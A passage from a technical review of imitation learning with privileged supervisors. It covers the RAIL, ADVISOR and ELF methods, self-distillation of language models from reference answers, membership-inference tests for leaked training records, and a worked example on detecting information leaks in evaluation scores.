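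In the Corners task, for example, the goal is in a random corner of a 9-by-9 grid, and only the supervisor's observation includes which one. A supervisor that can't use this information has to visit the corners in turn, which takes at most 28 moves from the centre. The other tasks involve crossing a field of obstacles with a narrow view, collecting boxes in a room, and making a simulated robot run using partly masked images. The learners' success rates, or returns for the running task, were:

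| Training method | Corners | Obstacles | Boxes | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 24% | 12% | 28% | −268 |
| DAgger | 38% | 15% | 84% | −484 |
| SITT | 37% | 74% | 49% | 721 |
| Reinforcement learning without a supervisor | 100% | 100% | 78% | 1,824 |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% | 2,510 |

SITT, an earlier method, penalises the supervisor for behaviour the learner can't imitate. The fourth row matters most for judging the remedy because, on Corners and the obstacle course, a learner with no supervisor did as well as RAIL and better than every other learner with a supervisor.

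Mammadov and colleagues also ran two controls. When they gave the learners the supervisor's observations, or unmasked images in the running task, every competing method matched or approached the supervisor. This suggests that the low scores come from the missing information and not from poor implementations. They also trained a separate network to predict the goal corner from the supervisor's embedding at the start of an episode. Its predictions were correct 25.4 per cent of the time, close to the 25 per cent expected by chance.

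That result depends on not letting reinforcement learning update the encoders. When the researchers allowed it, the supervisor still solved Corners every time, but the learner's success rate fell to 28 per cent, presumably because the embeddings had begun to encode the goal's position again. Mammadov and colleagues do not guarantee that the learner can always reproduce a RAIL supervisor, so an experimenter should repeat the prediction check on each new task.

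A supervisor trained in either of these ways is part of the method under test. It has learned from the task's reward, and a learner with different observations would get a different supervisor, so two methods no longer receive the same labels. The score can still show which complete procedure works better, provided the experimenter counts the steps spent training the supervisor. Warrington and colleagues did so in the grid worlds by starting the learning curve of ordinary imitation only after its supervisor had finished training.

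### Mixing imitation with reward

If the supervisor has to stay as it is, the learner can use reward to make up for what the labels lack. ADVISOR, from *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, decides in each state how much to rely on imitation:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_s\bigl[w(s)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}(s)+(1-w(s))\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}(s)\bigr],\qquad w(s)=e^{-\alpha d(s)}.$$

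The method sets the weight $w$ by adding a second output to the learner's network and training it only to imitate the supervisor. The distance $d(s)$ measures how far this output's action probabilities are from the supervisor's, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. If the supervisor always takes one action and the second output gives that action a probability $p$, the weight is $p^\alpha$.

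With $\alpha=4$, the weight in Poisoned Doors is 1/81, because the second output can do no better than chance among three doors and $p$ is therefore 1/3. The learner then relies almost entirely on reward, which allows it to find the code. When the second output gives the supervisor's action a probability of 0.95, the weight is 0.81 and imitation dominates.

The weight measures how predictable the supervisor is, so it can be high even when the supervisor's action is a bad one to copy. Suppose the child behind the truck appeared in only 5 per cent of trials. The supervisor would drive on at speed in the other 95 per cent, so the weight in those trials would again be about 0.81, and the learner would mostly copy the speed. If the penalty for hitting a child is large enough, the learner should instead slow down every time.

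On the grid of walls that starts in the dark, where imitation-only methods scored 0.11 out of 1, ADVISOR scored 0.45. On a similar dark grid with lava, it scored 0.80 and every other method scored 0. Weihs and colleagues designed these tasks to expose the imitation gap, so their results on two standard navigation tasks are a better test of general usefulness. The table gives success rates after 10 per cent of training and at the end:

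| Method | Reaching a point | Finding an object |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 35.5%, then 76.7% | 8.8%, then 13.6% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 54.7%, then 79.0% | 11.1%, then 31.6% |
| Both, with a fixed weight | 56.7%, then 78.2% | 11.7%, then 19.8% |
| ADVISOR | 67.3%, then 88.2% | 22.7%, then 29.9% |

ADVISOR learned faster on both tasks, but reinforcement learning alone ended with a higher success rate on object finding. An experimenter who stopped the object-finding runs early would have reported a large advantage for ADVISOR.

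In *Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them*, Walsman, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ask when reward is necessary. Warrington and colleagues had given a *sufficient* condition for learning from labels alone: the learner can reproduce the optimal informed policy exactly. That condition is stricter than necessary. In the tail-light example, the learner couldn't reproduce the driver, yet the clone was as good as any uninformed policy. Walsman and colleagues give *necessary* criteria, which any supervisor must meet for its advice alone to lead the learner to the best uninformed policy.

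ELF Distillation, short for Explorer Learning from Follower, is a method for supervisors that don't meet the criteria. One policy, the follower, imitates the supervisor. An estimate of the follower's expected return then guides the exploration of a second policy, the explorer, which learns from reward. The explorer can therefore benefit from the supervisor's information without having to unlearn the supervisor's behavior. The method outperformed several strong alternatives on tasks in grid worlds and in the 3D game environment VizDoom.

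Other methods start with imitation and gradually reduce the supervisor's influence to zero. In *PriPG-RL*, Amiri, Amiri and colleagues (2026) used an informed planner to help train a four-legged robot. They warn against phasing out the guidance completely, because the learner still can't tell the hidden states apart once it ends and may forget the safe behaviour it had learned.

A learner that trains on reward has a source of information that a clone lacks, so beating the clone is weak evidence that the learner uses the supervisor well. Reinforcement learning alone and a fixed-weight mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning are more informative baselines, provided both get the same number of environment steps as the learner. Weihs and colleagues included both. On nine of their thirteen tasks, they also tuned every method equally, training each with 50 randomly chosen settings and reporting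 the expected best score from ten settings.

### When copying the informed supervisor is enough

All of these remedies are unnecessary if the learner can work out the hidden state from what it normally sees. A task is *decodable* if the last $L$ observations and actions determine the state exactly. According to Song and colleagues' summary, Cai and colleagues proved in 2024 that if a learner has access to the state while training on such a task, the time and data it needs grow only polynomially with the size of the task, however large $L$ is. Without that access, the number of samples needed may grow as $A^L$, where $A$ is the number of actions. With four actions and $L = 10$, this is about a million.

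Exact decodability is rare in tasks with camera images, so Song and colleagues define an approximate version. At step $t$, the *decodability error* is

$$\epsilon_t=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[1-\max_s P(s\mid \text{history up to } t)\Bigr].$$

If the history leaves the learner 90 per cent sure of one state, the error is 0.1. When the total return lies between 0 and 1, a learner that averages the supervisor's policy over the states its history allows loses at most $2\sum_t\epsilon_t$ compared with the supervisor, where $\epsilon_t$ is the error at step $t$. An error of 0.1 in the first two steps and none afterwards limits the loss to 0.4. With the same error in each of 50 steps, the bound is 10, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1.

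Whether the error fades depends on how predictably the state changes. Suppose a sensor misreads the state 1 per cent of the time. If the state changes predictably, earlier readings help correct a wrong one, and the uncertainty disappears. If the state jumps at random at every step, earlier readings are useless, so no learner can reproduce the supervisor. Reinforcement learning doesn't require this, because it trains the learner to choose the best action given an unreliable reading.

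Song and colleagues tested this on simulated bodies that walk or run, with learners that saw recent camera images and a supervisor that saw the full state. Without added randomness, DAgger got the best results on all three bodies and reached them sooner than reinforcement learning, even counting the time to train the supervisor. Cloning kept up only on the easiest body. They then added random noise to the motors. As the noise increased, reinforcement learning generally gained on DAgger, and it overtook DAgger at the higher levels. Giving the learner more images sometimes improved reinforcement learning but not DAgger.

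Song and colleagues also varied the length of an episode from 50 to 450 steps. The clones' losses grew strongly with length, and DAgger's grew less. In similar tasks, Foster and colleagues had found that length had little effect when the learner could reproduce the supervisor. Song and colleagues conclude that the mismatch in information between supervisor and learner may be a more basic cause of compounding errors than a shortage of data.

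Their last experiment changes the supervisor again, but only slightly. The learner's task had motor noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, and they trained supervisors at noise levels from 0.1 to 0.5. Some supervisors trained with more noise produced better learners than the one trained at 0.2, by a large margin on the humanoid body and a small one on the dog.

Training the supervisor with more noise probably helps because the supervisor then acts more similarly in similar states. The learner can imitate a supervisor that takes the same action in two states even if it can't tell those states apart. The benefit disappeared when the learner's task had no noise. Of the remedies, this one interferes least with a comparison, because the supervisor stays frozen and the type of label doesn't change. However, the optimal policy for the task may be the wrong default supervisor.

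### Choosing a remedy

The right choice depends first on whether the learner can infer the hidden variable. An experimenter can estimate this with a prediction check like the one in the leak audit, using histories that include episodes from a policy that explores. In Tiger Door, an informed supervisor never presses the button that reveals the hazard's location, so an experimenter who used only its recordings would wrongly conclude that the learner can't find out where the hazard is.

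It also matters whether the learner must explore deliberately to find the variable. One way to tell is to list the actions that help only by revealing information, such as pressing a button or turning a camera, and check whether the supervisor ever takes them. If the learner needs these actions and the supervisor never takes them, plain copying will probably fail.

The third consideration is whether training may use reward. For some entries marked "no" below, the experimenter must still know the goal well enough to write a planner, even though the learner never receives a reward.

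| Can the learner infer the hidden variable? | Does that take deliberate exploration? | Is reward available in training? | What to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | DAgger with the informed supervisor |
| Yes | No | Yes | DAgger; if the environment is noisy, also reinforcement learning and a supervisor trained with extra noise |
| Yes | Yes | No | A supervisor that has to search, or one that gives only advice the learner could act on, as in LEAP |
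| Yes | Yes | Yes | A supervisor that has to search, A2D, RAIL, ADVISOR or ELF Distillation |
| No | Not applicable | No | A supervisor restricted to the learner's observations |
| No | Not applicable | Yes | Reinforcement learning alone, then A2D or ADVISOR if it learns too slowly |

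## Reference answers as privileged information in language model training

A language model's actions are tokens (words or parts of words), and its observation is the text so far. Fine-tuning a model on human-written answers is therefore behavioural cloning, with the writer's next token as the label. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, also describe fine-tuning on worked solutions as imitation of an expert's recordings. This fine-tuning has the usual weakness of cloning, because the model never trains on text it generated itself.

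### Cloning people who know more than the model

The knowledge of people who write reference answers acts as privileged information, even if nobody intended it to. Someone who writes that a composer was born in Graz may have looked it up, but the training data contain only the question and the answer. Policy averaging then predicts how the clone will respond to a question it can't answer.

Suppose the model can narrow the birthplace down to four towns, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the writers always knew the right one. The best clone names each town with those probabilities, so it is right 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 30 per cent of the time. It states every guess as flatly as the writers stated facts, because no demonstration contains "I don't know". If the writers had admitted ignorance on 5 per cent of such questions, the clone would also admit it on 5 per cent, although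 it does not know the answer to any of them.

A model that instead knows more than the writers it imitates is too cautious, because it copies their doubts and asks for information it already has. The model and the writers can also differ in skill when they have the same information. People who are good at mental arithmetic seldom use a calculator, so a model that imitates them will seldom use one either, even if it is bad at arithmetic. Reference answers in mathematics are privileged because of a gap in skill rather than information, since a good enough reasoner could work them out from the problem.

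Training on reward can correct the overconfidence, but only if the reward penalises wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0, the clone averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 and would score higher by abstaining. Many mathematics benchmarks give 0 for both a wrong answer and no answer, so guessing never lowers the score.

Later experiments partly support the prediction. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied the share of fine-tuning examples that stated facts new to the model, then tested the model on questions it had to answer without looking anything up. The model learned the new facts much more slowly than the ones that matched what it already knew. As it learned the new facts, its tendency to give false answers rose linearly.

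That rise fits the argument, but the study was designed to measure how well the model still used its existing knowledge. Policy averaging doesn't predict that this will get worse, as long as the model can tell familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two findings that help separate the causes. Kang and colleagues found that when a fine-tuned model is asked a question it can't answer, it imitates the training answers to unfamiliar examples. Averaging predicts this, which suggests labelling those examples "I don't know". Sun and colleagues found that learning a new fact makes the words of its answer more probable even in unrelated contexts. This is a side effect of how the weights store facts, so a better-matched demonstrator might not remove it.

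### On-policy self-distillation step by step

Zhao and colleagues use a reference solution as privileged information on purpose. In their method, on-policy self-distillation, the supervisor is a copy of the learner, so any advantage it has must come from what it reads. Training repeats four steps:

1. The learner reads a problem and writes an answer of up to 1,024 tokens.
2. A frozen copy of the original model reads the problem, the reference solution, an instruction to solve the problem in its own way, and then the learner's answer. It writes nothing. At each position in the answer, it gives a probability for every possible next token.
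3. The training program measures how far the learner's own probabilities are from the copy's at each position.
4. It adjusts the learner's weights to reduce that difference and leaves the copy unchanged.

As in DAgger, the supervisor labels situations that the learner has reached, but each label is far more detailed because it gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Robert and Qader put the Qwen3 models' vocabulary at about 150,000 tokens, so the labels for a 1,024-token answer contain roughly 150 million probabilities.

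Let $x$ be the problem, $r$ the reference, $y$ the learner's answer and $y_{<n}$ the part of it before position $n$. With $p_0$ for the frozen copy, $p_\theta$ for the learner and $v$ for a token in the vocabulary, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{n=1}^{|y|}\sum_{v}p_0(v\mid x,r,y_{<n})\,\log\frac{p_0(v\mid x,r,y_{<n})}{p_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<n})}\right].$$

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The reference $r$ appears only in the copy's input. Zhao and colleagues also cap the contribution of each vocabulary item, because stylistic words outweighed mathematical ones without the cap.

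For a two-token example, take the earlier problem of counting the numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or by 5, where the answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. The learner has written "33 + 20" and goes on with "=" and "53". Suppose only two tokens are plausible at each position, and leave out the cap:

| Text so far | Possible next tokens | Learner's probabilities | Supervisor's probabilities | Divergence |
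|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 + 20 | "−" or "=" | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 33 + 20 = | "53" or "47" | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.31 |

The loss is the average, 0.34. At the first position, training makes the minus sign more likely, which is the needed correction. At the second, it makes "47" more likely after "33 + 20 =", which is false arithmetic. The supervisor favours 47 there because the answer is in its input. Training's effect on each token is proportional to the difference between the two probabilities, so the harmful effect (0.3) is three quarters as strong as the useful one (0.4).

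Zhao and colleagues report that self-distillation matched GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, on competition mathematics while generating far fewer tokens. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* compared the two after 50 training steps on three Qwen3 models. On the smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, self-distillation raised the score from 34.0 to 38.0 per cent using 0.66 hours of GPU time, while GRPO reached 37.1 per cent using 114 hours. But self-distillation lowered the score of the 4-billion-parameter model from 62.3 to 60.1 per cent and that of the 8-billion-parameter model from 64.1 to 60.8 per cent.

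### What the reference adds to distillation

If the supervisor, a frozen copy of the learner, had the learner's prompt and settings, the two would assign the same probabilities at every position and the loss would start at zero. Anything that changes the supervisor's probabilities therefore creates a training signal, even if it carries no information about the answer. Giving the supervisor the reference answer has this effect, and so does turning on *thinking mode*, in which Qwen3 models write out a long stretch of reasoning before they answer. The original method often turns this mode on for the supervisor and off for the learner, so the supervisor has two advantages, of which only the reference answer is privileged information.

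A *reference-free control* removes the reference but keeps everything else the same, including the supervisor's thinking mode. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation* ran this control on the three Qwen3 models. Tested with thinking on, the models averaged 53.5 per cent before training, 56.2 after training with full solutions, and 55.4 after training with no reference. Distillation across the two modes therefore accounts for 1.9 of the 2.7 points that would otherwise be credited to the solutions.

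An *unrelated-reference control* gives the supervisor a worked solution in the same style, but to a different problem. If the learner improves as much with this solution as with the correct one, the improvement can't have come from information about how to solve the problem.

#### AMPLE-MATH: six references with the same answer

*What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* introduced AMPLE-MATH, a set of 5,319 problems that each have six references. They range from the bare answer to a complete record of a model's reasoning, and all six end with the same answer. This separates the effect of more explanation from the effect of the answer itself. The learner answered directly in training, the supervisor had thinking on, and the final test on 384 held-out problems also had thinking on. Qwen3-1.7B improved as follows after 100 steps:

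| What the supervisor read besides the problem | Average length in tokens | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1.80 |
| The answer to another problem | 13 | 1.67 |
| The correct answer | 13 | 2.41 |
| The central idea | 76 | 2.15 |
| The main steps in order | 284 | 2.80 |
| A polished solution | 526 | 3.10 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 841 | 2.54 |
| The complete reasoning | 4,916 | 2.38 |

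Training with the polished solution as the reference scored 1.30 points higher than training with no reference (95 per cent interval 0.20 to 2.41), but the difference is no longer significant after correcting for testing six references. The central idea, the main steps and the summary were each used in only one training run.

The gains without a reference were largest on problems that the untrained model had never solved in four direct attempts. With thinking on, the untrained model solved these problems 62 per cent of the time. Both modes use the same weights, so the training may have made an existing ability easier to use.

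The reference's relevance mattered somewhat. When the supervisor read a polished solution to a different problem, cut to the same length, the learner scored about 2 points lower than when the supervisor read the solution to the correct problem. The learner still scored 1.63 points above the untrained model, close to the result with no reference. In a second model, SmolLM3-3B, the complete reasoning added 2.0 points over no reference after 50 steps. By step 100, every version of that learner had fallen below the untrained model, so the reference's apparent effect depends on when training stops.

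#### Full solutions, bare answers and unrelated solutions

The other September study took a different approach to the mode problem, matching the supervisor's mode to the learner's. It then trained five models with three kinds of reference, at two limits on the length of the learner's answers. The untrained models averaged 49.6 per cent, and the scores changed by:

| Supervisor's reference | Answers up to 256 tokens | Answers up to 1,024 tokens |
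|---|---|---|
| Full solution | +0.9 | −1.0 |
| Solution to an unrelated problem | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Bare answer | −3.7 | −5.0 |

Giving the supervisor a solution to a different problem did less damage than giving it only the correct answer. When the supervisor saw only an answer, its correctness made little difference. On a subset of problems with whole-number answers, Qwen3-1.7B rose from 34.0 to 39.9 per cent with correct answers and to 42.2 with wrong ones. OLMo-3-7B-Think fell from 63.5 to 57.4 with correct answers and to 58.9 with wrong ones. These are single training runs, so the small advantage of the wrong answers means little. But if the supervisors had been passing on the answers, the wrong ones should have led to clearly lower scores than the correct ones.

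#### When the wrong solution teaches better

Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, found an even larger reversal in August. Their learners never used thinking mode, in training or in the test. For Qwen3-8B, the average scores were:

| Supervisor's mode | Reference | Trained and tested on mathematics | Trained on science, tested mostly on science |
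|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | n/a | 35.6% | 52.8% |
| Direct | Correct solution | 59.5% | 53.3% |
| Direct | Another problem's solution | 67.6% | 53.7% |
| Thinking | Correct solution | 59.4% | 60.7% |
| Thinking | None | 60.3% | 60.8% |

The tests applied a heavier repetition penalty to learners with a direct supervisor, so comparisons within each mode are more reliable. In mathematics with a direct supervisor, learners scored 8.1 points higher when the supervisor saw an unrelated solution than when it saw the correct one. Perhaps any worked solution leads the supervisor to favour careful reasoning, while the correct one also biases it towards the known answer. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) likewise found that using another problem's solution can preserve or improve the result.

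With a thinking supervisor, the correct reference helped the two smaller Qwen3 models on several mathematics tests, but removing it improved the smallest model's scores on all three science tests. Shrestha and Tessier also compared the changes in the learner's probabilities with the changes the reference caused in the supervisor's. References from other problems reproduced most of the similarity, so a learner that moves towards its supervisor may not have learned anything from the reference.

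#### Where the information gets lost

*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, October 2026) found that the supervisor can use the solution. On problems that Qwen3-4B had failed in 12 attempts, giving it the solution raised its success rate from 1.1 to 64.2 per cent. When it had to continue from an answer that already contained an error, the solution raised its success rate from 66.0 to 88.5 per cent.

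The supervisor was much worse at recognising the errors. Across the three model sizes, supervisors with the solution flagged only 13.0 to 25.5 per cent of the partial answers that contained a mistake. A supervisor can evidently finish a faulty answer correctly by using the solution it was given, without locating the fault. This matters because the method uses only the supervisor's next token at each point in the learner's own text, and the supervisor never finishes an answer.

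Qiu and Agarwal then trained learners with and without the solution in the supervisor's prompt, with the supervisor thinking and the learner answering directly. Learners whose supervisors had only the problem did better in the direct test, by 1.4 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 15.2 at 4 billion and 8.6 at 8 billion, though the 1.4-point difference may be chance. In AMPLE-MATH, the reference-free learner also beat the one taught with the complete reasoning, by 10.8 points when tested without thinking, partly because it wrote longer answers. Shrestha and Tessier found almost no difference at 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect depends on training details that no one has identified.

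A reference answer may help more if the experimenter shows less of it. Robert and Qader describe a comparison in which a critique that rewrote only the learner's wrong steps beat the reference solution by 5.3 points. In another, with a stronger model as supervisor, learners scored 59.5 per cent when the supervisor had the final answer, 63.0 when it had nothing extra and 71.3 when it had step-by-step hints. This resembles the result for LEAP, where a moderately privileged supervisor taught best. There may be no single best amount, however. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared full solutions with bare answers and three kinds of abstract hint, and the best choice varied with model size and task.

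### Harm to models that reason at length

Performance falls most consistently in models that already reason at length. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) found that these models get worse after training with a privileged supervisor, and that the decline grows with the amount of context withheld from the learner. Supervision from a larger model without privileged information improved them, but giving the larger model that information reversed the gains. The largest drop Robert and Qader report is 17 per cent of the original score.

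The proposed explanation is that a supervisor given the reference answer has no need to express uncertainty, so it assigns less probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe", which often begin a check or a change of approach. The learner then stops generating alternatives, though it still needs them when no solution is available.

AMPLE-MATH's experiments cast doubt on part of this. Qwen's supervisor lowered the probability of hesitation words both when the learner answered directly and when it reasoned at length, but the learner improved in the first case and got worse in the second. Removing those words from the loss barely changed how often the learner used them and did not raise its accuracy. The two conditions also differ in more than hesitation, because training supervised only the first 1,024 tokens of each answer, which covers all of a direct answer but only the opening of a long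 one.

The unrelated-reference control helps explain harm as well as gains. With answers of up to 1,024 tokens, an unrelated solution lowered the average score as much as the correct one did, so some of the damage must come from the altered prompt rather than from knowledge of the answer.

The damage can also be far larger than a few points. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation*, the score of a 4-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on worked solutions fell from 34.7 to 2.0 per cent after self-distillation. The share of its answers in the required format also fell, from 89 to 3 per cent. Many of the lost points may therefore reflect answers that the grader could not find, so a report of such a collapse should give both the score and the share of correctly formatted answers.

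### How the reference still gets through

A learner that never sees a reference answer can still learn to act as if it had. *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (Zhang, 2026) shows a trained model referring to a "reference solution" when answering a problem that came without one. The supervisor had a reference solution in its prompt, so it made sense for the supervisor to mention it, and the learner copied the habit.

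Zhang measured the mismatch by scoring the same partial answers with and without the solution in the prompt, and calculating the probability that the supervisor gave to tokens that were implausible under the learner at that point. This probability rose towards the end of an answer and was higher when the reference was longer. In answers of more than 1,024 tokens, it grew substantially over the last 40 per cent. By then the learner may have taken its own route through the problem, while the supervisor still favours the reference's ending, as it favoured "47" in the two-token example.

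Zhang's remedy uses two supervisors, one that reads the first half of the reference and one that reads all of it. The learner's target $q$ starts from the first supervisor's probabilities and moves part of the way towards the second's:

$$\log q=\log q_{\text{half}}+\lambda\,(\log q_{\text{full}}-\log q_{\text{half}})-C,$$

where $C$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the half-informed supervisor gives "47" a probability of 0.1, as the learner does, and the fully informed one gives it 0.4. With $\lambda=0.6$, the target is 0.25.

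This raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on seven benchmarks to 70.3, compared with 67.9 with a supervisor that had the full reference, 62.4 with cloning and 58.2 before training. The average number of shortcuts counted at each checkpoint fell from 13.0 to 7.5, so some leakage remained. The comparison has no control without a reference or with an unrelated one, so it shows that one use of the reference works better than another, but not how much of the 12-point gain came from the reference.

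The weights can also retain traces of individual training records. Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Leaky Students* with *membership inference*. In this test, an attacker who already has a problem and its reference answer tries to tell whether a model trained on them. Their motivating example is a hospital whose confidential notes guide the supervisor while the learner sees only the case descriptions.

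On one mathematics model, the probability of the reference answer was almost useless for detecting whether the model had trained on a record, because the training method never teaches the model to reproduce that answer. Lu and colleagues instead had the model write eight new answers for each record. They compared the probability it gave each token with the highest probability given by any of eight other models, none of which had trained on that record. They counted a token as evidence of training on the record if the suspect model gave it a higher probability than all eight did.

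The attack's score is how often it ranks a randomly chosen training record above a randomly chosen outside one, where guessing gives 0.5. Across 15 models in mathematics, medicine and programming, it averaged 0.875, while the best existing attack on each model averaged 0.614. An attacker who could see only the model's text, and not its probabilities, scored between 0.66 and 0.85. Most of these models had a separate model as supervisor. In the one test of self-distillation, the attack was weaker at every checkpoint but grew stronger as training went on.

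These scores don't isolate the reference's contribution. The learner trained on the problems in the training records and never saw the outside ones, so some of the trace probably comes from training on the problems themselves. A fairer test of what passes through the supervisor would train on every problem and give the supervisor references for only half of them.

Withholding the reference from the learner's input thus ensures only that the learner can't read it. Whether the reference caused a gain is a question for the controls, and limiting what the weights retain requires a change to the training itself. Lu and colleagues tried two such changes on Qwen3-1.7B. One trains a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA. The other also limits the influence of each record and adds random noise. The results for mathematics were:

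| Training | Attack score | Gain on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0.92 | 5.0 points |
| Added weights only | 0.65 | 2.5 points |
| Added weights with limits and noise | 0.49 | 1.7 points |

The last version made the attack no better than guessing but lost two thirds of the gain. An experiment with public mathematics problems doesn't need to make that tradeoff. It does need test problems whose reference answers never appeared in the supervisor's prompt during training, because keeping them out of the learner's input is not enough to make the test fresh.

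## Running a comparison and reading its scores: a worked example

A treasure is in one of five rooms, each equally likely. An agent enters one room at a time until it finds the treasure. Its score is the number of visits this takes, including repeat visits to the same room, so lower is better. The supervisor is given the treasure's location, while the learner observes only what is in the rooms it enters. The task is small enough to calculate every score in advance, which makes a wrong result easy to recognise.

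### The reference points

The supervisor goes straight to the treasure and scores 1. The best uninformed policy tries the rooms in any order without repeating any. It is equally likely to find the treasure on any of its five visits, so it averages (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5)/5 = 3.

A clone without memory has the same input before every visit, and each room is the supervisor's label a fifth of the time. Because of policy averaging, the clone picks each room with probability 1/5 on every visit, including rooms it has just found empty, so it needs 1/0.2 = 5 visits on average. An untrained policy that picks rooms at random also averages 5 visits, so training on the demonstrations has not helped this clone.

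### What the recordings leave open

Giving the clone a memory doesn't reliably help. Every recording consists of a single successful visit, so none shows what to do after finding an empty room. A clone that then tries a new room fits the data as well as one that keeps returning to the same room. The clone that tries new rooms averages 3 visits, while the one that returns to the same room finds the treasure on its first visit or never. If the experimenter stops each episode after 20 visits, that second clone averages 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 20 = 16.2 visits. A real network's behavior after finding an empty room depends on its design and its random starting weights.

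The bandit that Swamy and colleagues studied also has five options and a hidden right one, but their supervisor sometimes chose wrongly, so the recordings included failures. The supervisor in this example never chooses wrongly. Suppose the clone visits room 2 and finds it empty. If the treasure were in room 2, the supervisor would have chosen that room, but the visit would not have been empty, so the clone's off-policy posterior gives room 2 a weight of 1 × 0. If the treasure were in any other room, the visit would have been empty, but the supervisor would never have chosen room 2, so each of those rooms gets 0 × 1. All the weights are zero, so the posterior is undefined.

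The learner needs information beyond the recordings. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) uses prior beliefs about the reward, which can lead the agent to explore where the demonstrations give no guidance. The supervisor can also label the learner's own histories. If the learner has found room 2 empty, the label is equally likely to be any of the other four rooms. After two empty rooms, it is equally likely to be any of the remaining three. The learner therefore picks at random among the rooms it hasn't tried, and needs 3 tries on average.

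| Learner | Trained on the supervisor's recordings | Trained on labels for its own histories |
|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 5 | 5 |
| Remembers visited rooms | Anything from 3 to 16.2, with a limit of 20 visits | 3 |

The learner needs both changes. An experimenter who tested on-policy labels only on learners without memory would wrongly conclude that they make no difference.

### When the location leaks

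Suppose a programming error sometimes puts the treasure's location in the learner's input, and the learner then goes straight there. If this happens in a fraction $p$ of episodes and the learner otherwise averages $m$ visits, its new average is $p+(1-p)m$.

| Learner | Episodes with a leak | Average visits | Treasure found on first visit | More than five visits needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best uninformed policy | None | 3 | 20% | 0% |
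| Best uninformed policy | 30% | 2.4 | 44% | 0% |
| Clone without memory | None | 5 | 20% | 33% |
| Clone without memory | 50% | 3 | 60% | 16% |

No policy can average below 3 without the hidden information, so an average of 2.4 shows that there is a leak. The clone's average of 3 matches that of perfect search, even though the clone still can't search at all. The average reveals a leak only if it is lower than the best score possible without the hidden information, and a leak can help a poor learner a lot without bringing its average that low.

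The share of treasures found on the first visit is a better check here, because no uninformed policy can exceed 20 per cent. Dilger (2023), in *Wordle*, used the same reasoning to detect cheating in a word game. A player who picks a possible answer at random has a 0.043 per cent chance of being right on the first guess, but the daily share of players who were right never fell below 0.2 per cent in four months. Dilger had to treat popular opening words separately, because everyone who starts with such a word is right on the day it is the answer. Similarly, a learner that always starts in room 1 will beat 20 per cent if the test puts the treasure there too often. The experimenter can prevent this by placing the treasure in each room equally often.

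Some leaks pass both checks. Suppose the clone receives the treasure's location only after an empty first visit, and in only 62.5 per cent of those cases. It finds the treasure on its first visit 20 per cent of the time and averages 3 visits, the same as a perfect searcher. The leak is visible in the second-visit success rate, which is 70 per cent for the clone and 25 per cent for a perfect searcher.

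An impossibly high score is harder to recognise when nobody knows the best score possible without a leak. *When Administrative Networks Fail* (2025), a study of predicting which engineering students will drop out, found a leak because its models made perfect predictions. Removing the leak lowered the score from a perfect 1.00 to about 0.94. A leak that raised the score only to 0.96 might have gone unnoticed.

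Leaks can also reach the baseline, and checking the new method for suspiciously good results won't reveal them. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) examines a benchmark that compares AI agents with and without added skills. The maintainers' records flag 58 of 2,333 trials because a skill loaded abnormally or leaked into the condition that was supposed to have none. If the treasure's location leaked to the clone at that rate, 2.5 per cent, the clone's average would fall only from 5 to 4.9. The experimenter would have to audit the inputs to find such a leak.

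### Normalised scores and what to report beside them

Researchers often rescale scores so that different tasks share one scale. When lower scores are better, they can divide the supervisor's score by the learner's. They can also set a random policy's score to 0 and the supervisor's to 1. Both methods can misrank learners that have different information.

Suppose a second learner gets a clue that narrows the treasure's location down to two rooms. The best policy with this clue averages 1.5 visits, but this learner averages 2.

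| Learner | Average visits | Supervisor's score divided by learner's | Random = 0, supervisor = 1 | Random = 0, best policy with the same information = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect search, no clue | 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Imperfect search with the clue | 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Perfect search with a 30% leak | 2.4 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 1.30 |
| Clone without memory | 5 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

The learner with the clue scores higher than the perfect searcher on both scales based on the supervisor, although it makes worse use of what it knows. The leaking learner's scores on those two scales are unremarkable, but it scores 1.30 on the last scale. That should be impossible, so the experimenter shouldn't cut scores off at 1. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also keeps values outside its reference range, and warns that combined scores are comparable only if they use the same references.

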